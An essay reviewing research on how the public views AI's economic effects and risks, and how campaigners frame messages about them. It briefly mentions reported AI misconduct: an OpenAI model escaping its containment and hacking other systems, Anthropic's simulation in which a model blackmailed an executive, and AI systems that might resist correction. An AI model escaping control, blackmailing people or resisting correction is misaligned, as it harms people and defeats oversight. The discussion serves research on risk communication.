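People who expect much the same thing from AI can still want different remedies. The best recent evidence comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public to forecast AI's effects on the US economy and say which policies they supported. These participant counts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, which has the same title.

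In every group, the median forecasts were for the economy to grow by 2.5% a year and for the share of adults working or looking for work to fall slightly. On average, the public gave a 59% chance that AI progress by 2030 would be moderate or rapid, close to the economists' 61%.

The public and economists differed much more in the policies they preferred. Among the public, 57.1% supported a job guarantee, compared with only 13.7% of economists. Universal basic income, which pays everyone a regular sum whether or not they work, was supported by 47.9% of the public and 37.4% of economists. Economists preferred narrower measures, such as retraining for workers who lose their jobs, which 71.8% supported.

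Beliefs about how well the policies would work may explain part of the difference. For example, economists expected a basic income to reduce the share of adults in the workforce by two percentage points. But they expected the job guarantee to increase that share more than any of the other five policies in the study, and most still opposed it. They must have had other objections, perhaps to its cost or to the large role it would give government.

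The forecasting study is a comparison between groups, not an experiment, and economists differ from the public in many ways besides their forecasts. Similar median forecasts can also hide differences among the individual forecasts in each group. Expectations do predict some policy preferences among ordinary people. In the 2023 survey of Americans and Canadians by Magistro and her colleagues, those who expected AI to replace workers were more likely to support taxing automation. The forecasting study shows only that a group's expectations are not enough to predict which policies it wants.

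*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which surveyed officials in 2022 and 2023, similarly reports that party shaped their policy preferences more strongly than their expectations of AI's effects. Officials follow politics more closely than most people do, so the result may not apply to the public. But it shows how two people who agree about what AI will do can still disagree about taxes or welfare for longstanding political reasons.

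Support for a remedy also depends on the alternatives in the question. Bruenig (2026) described a poll by the Democratic firm Blue Rose Research on how to deal with unemployment caused by AI, in which 54% of Americans chose creating well-paid jobs and 17% chose direct income support. In the forecasting study, where respondents judged a basic income separately, 47.9% of the public supported it. Income support for the unemployed isn't quite the same as a basic income, and the two surveys had different respondents. Still, many people may accept a basic income but prefer a job, and they would be counted as supporters of both in a poll that covered one policy at a time.

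## How risk communication should respond

People who tell the public about AI's risks may want to inform people accurately, make them more concerned, or win their support for a policy. These aims often call for different messages. Ruth, the bookkeeper who expects software to take her job, could learn a lot from a dry account of how companies test AI systems, and might worry less afterwards. A film about a robot massacre could frighten her without teaching her anything. Neither would necessarily change her mind about a bill.

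The aims also need different tests. Researchers can test whether a message informs people by asking what they know afterward, but to test whether it wins support, they have to offer people a policy along with its costs, or see whether people sign a petition or give money.

A message can achieve one aim and miss another. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,654 American parents to read a factual climate report, an AI-written letter from someone living in the future, or a similar letter that claimed to come from their own future child. Both letters increased parents' concern for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on their support for climate policies or their donations to an environmental charity.

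Messages about AI can have a similarly uneven effect. In a May 2024 experiment, published in *Science Communication* in 2025, researchers gave Americans one of two mock news articles. One article, which 829 people read, promised better health care, safer streets and personalised teaching. The other, which 877 people read, covered the same topics but warned of errors, surveillance and unfeeling robots. A control group of 1,330 read only a definition of AI. The table shows how far each article moved answers on seven-point scales, compared with the control group.

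| What people rated | Hopeful article | Alarming article |
|---|---|---|
| AI's future effect on jobs, health care and other areas | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Whether benefits outweigh risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No clear change | +0.21 |
| Trust in science to solve problems | No clear change | −0.22 |
| Scientists should understand the problems before releasing more AI | No clear change | +0.31 |

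The alarming article changed expectations of AI almost four times as much as it changed views on regulation. Many people may already have considered regulation important, which would leave little room for an increase. The second and third rows are identical, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. Each article also combined several arguments, so the experiment can't show which of them worked. Campaigners could easily overlook the drop in trust in science, which matters because they may later need people to believe scientists.

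Shorter messages seem to have much less effect. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* reports an earlier experiment that used single sentences. Support for developing AI was 59% among people who read a hopeful sentence, 55% among those who read one that mentioned the end of humanity, and 58% among those who read neither. Adding pictures of menacing film robots made no difference.

### The case for starting with everyday harms

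Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. They work in advocacy, for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and want the public to press governments for stricter rules. They take extinction risk seriously but argue that talking about it doesn't get most people to act.

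Trippenbach and colleagues give psychological reasons for this. People avoid reminders of death, and when they can't, they tend to cling to the views they already have. People also underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast in which AI improves itself faster and faster feels unrealistic. And they engage more readily with information they can connect to their own lives, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. The researchers concede that these ideas come from research on other subjects and that they have no direct experimental evidence that the ideas apply to messages about AI.

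The paper also points out that three years of prominent warnings about extinction had not produced a mass movement. But neither had years of news about job losses. Google searches for "AI regulation" did rise in August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. Searches follow the news, though, and the paper acknowledges that they don't necessarily predict lasting activism.

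The main evidence is a test of 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. Each person answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four messages picked at random and chose the ones most and least likely to make them take an action such as signing a petition or contacting their representative. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about inequality and mental health did poorly. Messages about existential risk came last overall, although they came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

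This test measured only stated reactions. Nobody had the chance to act on them, for example by signing a petition, and people are not always good at predicting what will move them. There is also reason to doubt the winning theme, because people in the researchers' own focus groups cared about their jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

The method also ranks messages but doesn't show how well any of them works. Suppose a message about jobs would persuade six people in 100 to sign a petition and a message about extinction would persuade five. The method could rank the extinction message last, even though a campaign would lose little by using it. Or perhaps neither message would persuade anyone. To measure how well each message works, researchers could show each one to a random half of a sample, offer everyone a real petition and count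 the signatures.

Three messages are also too few to represent a theme. One mental health message, about a chatbot therapist that made someone doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled down the average for its theme. Different wording might have helped the existential risk messages too. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did fairly well, so people don't seem to reject every message about catastrophe. They may respond better when they can picture who would do the harm and how.

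### Choosing whom to address

Trippenbach and colleagues also recommend particular audiences. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). Respondents placed themselves between pairs of opposed statements on 15 questions about AI and the wider world. The researchers combined the answers into fewer dimensions and clustered respondents into 20 segments. They chose five segments whose members worried about some aspect of AI and were more likely than average to take civic action.

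They consider two of the five groups especially promising. Tech-Positive Urbanites, an estimated 20.2 million people across the five countries, are well-educated and often join protests and use AI. They are twice as likely as average to think that AI could soon do almost everything in their job. World Guardians, an estimated 31.2 million, are older and more affluent. They feel fairly safe in their own jobs but worry about future generations, climate change and AI in warfare, and 60% think there is too little regulation.

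Daniel, who uses AI every day and fears a system that escapes human control, has the Urbanites' mixture of enthusiasm and worry. A campaign that assumed worried people disliked AI would miss him. But this kind of clustering, like latent class analysis, can divide a population that has no natural groups, even when researchers choose the number of segments with the Bayesian information criterion, as they did here. The researchers also chose the Urbanites and Guardians because their members already tended to worry and to act. The published message test breaks its results down by age, sex and other characteristics, but not by segment. So there is evidence that the Urbanites and Guardians are politically active, but not that messages about everyday harms would persuade them more than other messages would.

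For someone who mainly wants to prevent a catastrophe, the plan depends on whether anger over chatbots and children leads to measures that also reduce larger risks. Trippenbach and colleagues hope it will lead to safety testing, independent audits and legal liability, which could do so, but they accept that it might lead only to age limits on chatbots. A campaign could make that less likely by asking for testing and audits from the start, but it would need evidence that concern about children increases support for those specific measures.

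The paper is also a year old, and its premise that AI ranks low among public concerns holds less well now. In Navigator Research's surveys, the share of Americans who put AI among their top five issues tripled between December 2025 and October 2026. Extinction may seem less abstract now that people have heard of real incidents with AI agents.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a way to use such incidents. In July and August 2026, the firm played messages to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. One sequence that worked with all the groups began with current problems, such as jobs and harm to children, then described an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped the closed environment meant to contain it and hacked others, and finally turned to possible catastrophes.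 This suggests that campaigners don't have to choose between everyday harms and large ones. But reactions in a focus group are even weaker evidence of political action than answers about petitions.

### The case for explaining the largest risks directly

Some campaigners think people will take the risk of extinction seriously if someone explains the argument properly. An hour's discussion, unlike a headline, gives enough room to explain why an AI system might resist correction.

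Greg Kestin and Nate Soares surveyed the audience at such a discussion at Harvard on March 11, 2026. Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Audience questions followed. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after. In both surveys, they estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

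The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, although 61% of attendees gave the same answer both times. Of the other 35 people, 29 moved up and six moved down. The median rose so much because attendees chose from seven ranges, and 50% and 70% are the midpoints of "40 to 60%" and "60 to 80%". A median calculated this way doesn't change until enough people switch ranges, and then it moves by a whole range. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%.

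The audience was also unusual in having chosen to spend an evening on a book that predicts everyone's death, so the event can't show whether most people avoid the subject. Even before the talk, their mean estimate was almost twice the 26% that Rethink Priorities estimated for American adults in 2023, though the questions differed. The comparison leaves out about half of those present, and people who found the talk unconvincing may have been less likely to fill in the second survey. Soares was also judging the effect of his own talk.

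Without a control group, nobody can tell how much of the change came from the argument. Some attendees may have raised their estimates because they thought the speaker or other attendees expected it, and others because thinking about any danger for an hour makes it seem more likely. If the organisers had let in a random half of the people who wanted to come and surveyed the other half at home, they could have compared the two groups.

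Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among the ten self-described experts, none raised theirs and two lowered them. The argument may have been new to the newcomers. But people with unsettled views might follow any fluent speaker, and a talk by someone who thought AI was safe might have lowered their estimates just as much.

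Two sets of findings suggest that reading about extreme AI risks can make people take them more seriously. In a pilot study by Wilson, people read a three-minute explanation of superintelligence, and 52% reported that they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophe. This is weak evidence, because people who have just read an argument may report a change out of politeness. Randomised experiments by Hoes and Gilardi are more convincing. Headlines about extinction made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, without clearly reducing concern about present harms.

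### What alarming articles changed

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, also tested longer readings. They recruited Americans with no background in computing through Prolific between January and May 2026, and each of the 815 people in the final sample read seven or eight pages. For 97 of them, the pages were "Doomsday" articles, taken from an overview of catastrophic risks, a news story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and Anthropic's report of a simulation in which its model blackmailed an executive.

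Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors to compare these readers' answers before and after. Here, a Bayes factor measures how many times better the data fit the hypothesis that opinions changed than the hypothesis that they stayed the same. It was about 147,000 for AI's overall effect on society, which readers now saw less favourably, and 37 for safety testing, in which they now had less confidence. Communicators who want people to support mandatory testing should take note of this loss of confidence, because someone who concludes that tests don't work has less reason to demand them.

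The evidence that readers of the Doomsday articles became more worried about losing control of AI was inconclusive, even though the articles were largely about that. This is probably because the questions changed between the two surveys. Before reading, people rated fairly mild statements, such as that AI can influence people's opinions. Afterwards they rated stronger ones, such as that humans may be unable to turn advanced systems off. Average agreement therefore fell in every group, including those who had read neutral articles. It fell by 0.69 and 0.75 points in the two groups that read about recommendation systems and by 0.29 and 0.41 in the two that read about language models, but by only 0.14 in the Doomsday group. Because participants were randomly assigned to the articles, the smaller fall suggests that the Doomsday articles did raise fear of losing control. The questions about safety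 testing also changed, so the drop in confidence in such testing is less certain than the Bayes factor implies. The question about AI's overall effect stayed the same.

The experiment mainly tested whether it matters if writers describe AI in human terms. Of the four groups that read neutral articles, two read that models "think" and "make decisions", and two read versions that described the same systems as mechanisms or tools. On 12 of 13 measures, the results favoured the hypothesis that the wording made no meaningful difference, and on the other they were inconclusive. Years of such language could still have an effect, but in a single article the argument probably matters far more than this choice of wording.

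### Explaining what AI is and who makes the choices

The FrameWorks Institute, whose earlier interviews found that Americans see AI as both a tool and a rival, has since tested ways to change how people think about it. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes its tests with 8,255 people between December 2022 and August 2024. Most of them, 7,867, took part in three survey experiments, in which they read one of 32 short messages or none. FrameWorks dates these surveys from July 2022 to March 2023, which doesn't fit its dates for the whole project, but they clearly took place when few people had much experience with chatbots. The table gives the main published effects, compared with people who read no message.

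| Message | Belief | Change |
|---|---|---|
| AI is only as good as its data (two versions) | AI is unbiased | −3.0% and −3.2% |
| | Biased AI causes harm | +2.8% to +7.2% |
| People are involved at every stage (two versions) | AI doesn't need humans | −4.4% and −6.2% |
| AI echoes society's biases | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.8% |
| AI echoes the interests of powerful people | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.5% |
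| AI amplifies society's biases | AI is unbiased | −4.0% |
| | Biased AI causes harm | +3.6% |

These effects are small, and some, including the 1.8% for the plain "echo" message, are too uncertain to count as evidence that the message worked. The surveys measured at least five kinds of outcome for each message, which makes at least 160 comparisons. Even if no message had any effect, we would expect about eight in 160 to pass the usual significance test by chance. People also answered just after reading the message, so some may have only repeated what it said.

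The published effects of these messages all concern beliefs about how AI works or whom it harms. The surveys also asked about policies, such as independent audits and the right to sue AI companies, but FrameWorks charts no effect on support for them. The messages may therefore help inform people, but there is little evidence that they win support for a policy.

On the basis of this work, FrameWorks Institute recommends that communicators define AI as a computer process for finding patterns in large amounts of data, then add that it isn't aware or conscious as humans are. It also recommends explaining that people choose the data, design the systems and decide how to use the results. Its August 2026 toolkit, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI*, advises against language suggesting that AI "thinks" or "decides". Hou and colleagues' experiment gives little support for avoiding such language,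 at least in short texts.

The advice about human choices is better. Both the tool picture and the takeover picture leave these choices out, and people who know that a company chose a system's training data can ask whether it chose well. The advice also works for catastrophic risks. Developers decide how much to test a system and what to connect it to, so communicators can discuss a takeover without presenting it as inevitable.

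The definition is more of a problem for anyone who wants to explain those risks. FrameWorks counts it as a success that people who had feared an AI takeover seemed reassured when they learned that AI isn't conscious. But a system doesn't need to be conscious to cause a catastrophe, any more than a virus does. It could cause one by pursuing a goal that its makers didn't intend, if they couldn't stop it. "Finding patterns" is also a poor description of an agent that can write software and use other people's computers. Someone who stopped worrying because of the definition would have done so without hearing the argument for the risk they feared.

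### Fitting the message to the audience

**An ambivalent audience.** People who both hope and fear already know that AI has benefits, so a message that denies them is likely to sound wrong. Campaigners would do better to present safety measures as a way to keep those benefits. A campaigner might tell Daniel that independent testing would let hospitals use AI with more confidence. There is good evidence that this audience exists, and that most people who love AI want more regulation of it. The evidence that this message works is much weaker, because none of these experiments compared messages that acknowledged benefits with messages that didn't. The mock-news experiment shows only that one-sided articles can shift people's views in either direction.

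If worry about AI runs along one scale, campaigners can vary how much they ask for instead of writing separate messages for believers and sceptics. Someone who is slightly worried might accept safety standards, while someone who is very worried might accept a slowdown. Campaigners can also start with whichever harm people find easiest to discuss, since those who worry about one danger tend to worry about others. The evidence for a general level of worry is fairly strong, but it doesn't show that increasing one fear will increase the rest, and Hoes and Gilardi found only modest signs of that.

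For people who judge AI issue by issue, communicators should describe a particular use of AI and call for a rule that fits it. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested single-issue messages on 2,142 Americans. A positive message about AI's environmental effects made people more optimistic about those effects, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies. The broader hopeful article in the mock-news experiment didn't reduce support for regulation. The comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that narrow messages can affect policy views more easily than broad ones.

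Campaigners also need to know which other issues their audience cares about. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, people who rejected the 2023 statement on extinction risk often said that other problems, particularly climate change, mattered more. So a message that ranks AI against other dangers could put off the World Guardians, who might have agreed with the same proposal without the ranking.

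People who form an opinion only when asked will seem very easy to persuade. Nearly any message will sway them for a few minutes, including the next one they hear from the other side. Communicators should first explain the basics, then say what experts disagree about, and give people time to think before asking for support. Several randomised experiments provide strong evidence that short messages change people's immediate answers. There is almost no evidence here about how long the changes last, because neither Hou and colleagues nor the mock-news researchers questioned people again weeks later.

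Undecided people may also rely heavily on who is speaking. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) reports that people view AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they think AI research causes unintended consequences. People might hear an AI scientist's warning as an expert's honest assessment or as a complaint from someone who helped create the problem. An experiment could test this by attributing the same warning to different speakers.

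Most audiences are mixed. The sequence that Engagious tested, from current problems to recent incidents to possible catastrophes, is a sensible choice when a communicator doesn't know who is listening. It gives people several places to start, and they can support rules for current problems without accepting that AI could cause a catastrophe.

### Changing opinions without improving understanding

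A message can raise concern about AI by making people's beliefs less accurate. Trippenbach and colleagues explain that people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example, so a news story about a teenager's suicide may make such deaths seem more common than they are. They then recommend vivid stories of present harms "regardless of how common they may be". Even a true story misleads readers if it leaves them thinking that chatbots often drive teenagers to suicide.

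Communicators should not give up such stories. One death can show that a company's safeguards failed, and a reader may understand that better from a case than from a statistic. But communicators should also say how often such cases are known to happen, or admit that nobody knows. Similarly, a speaker who gives a high probability of extinction should also say that other experts give much lower ones, and explain what they disagree about.

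A simple explanation can also mislead people. In one of FrameWorks' examples, a health insurer uses past spending to judge which patients need extra care. Black families have historically spent less, so the program labels them "high risk", and they don't get the care for that reason. This doesn't make sense, because high-risk patients are the ones who need extra care. A program that estimated need from spending would normally make the opposite mistake and treat people who had spent little as healthy. A reader could come away more convinced that AI can harm Black patients, which is largely correct, but with the wrong idea of how it does so. They might then support a rule that wouldn't help.

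People can also become more confident without understanding more. At the Harvard event, average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and it rose most among people who had known little about the subject. Kestin and Soares take this as evidence that people were updating their beliefs. That may be right, but a persuasive and mistaken speaker would produce the same result, and the survey had no questions about what people had learned.

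Researchers could check understanding directly by asking people, after a talk or an article, to explain how the harm would come about, estimate how common it is, and state the best objection to the message. They could then show everyone a good reply from the other side and ask for their opinion again a month later. If most people have returned to their original view, the message probably persuaded them only because they hadn't heard the objections.
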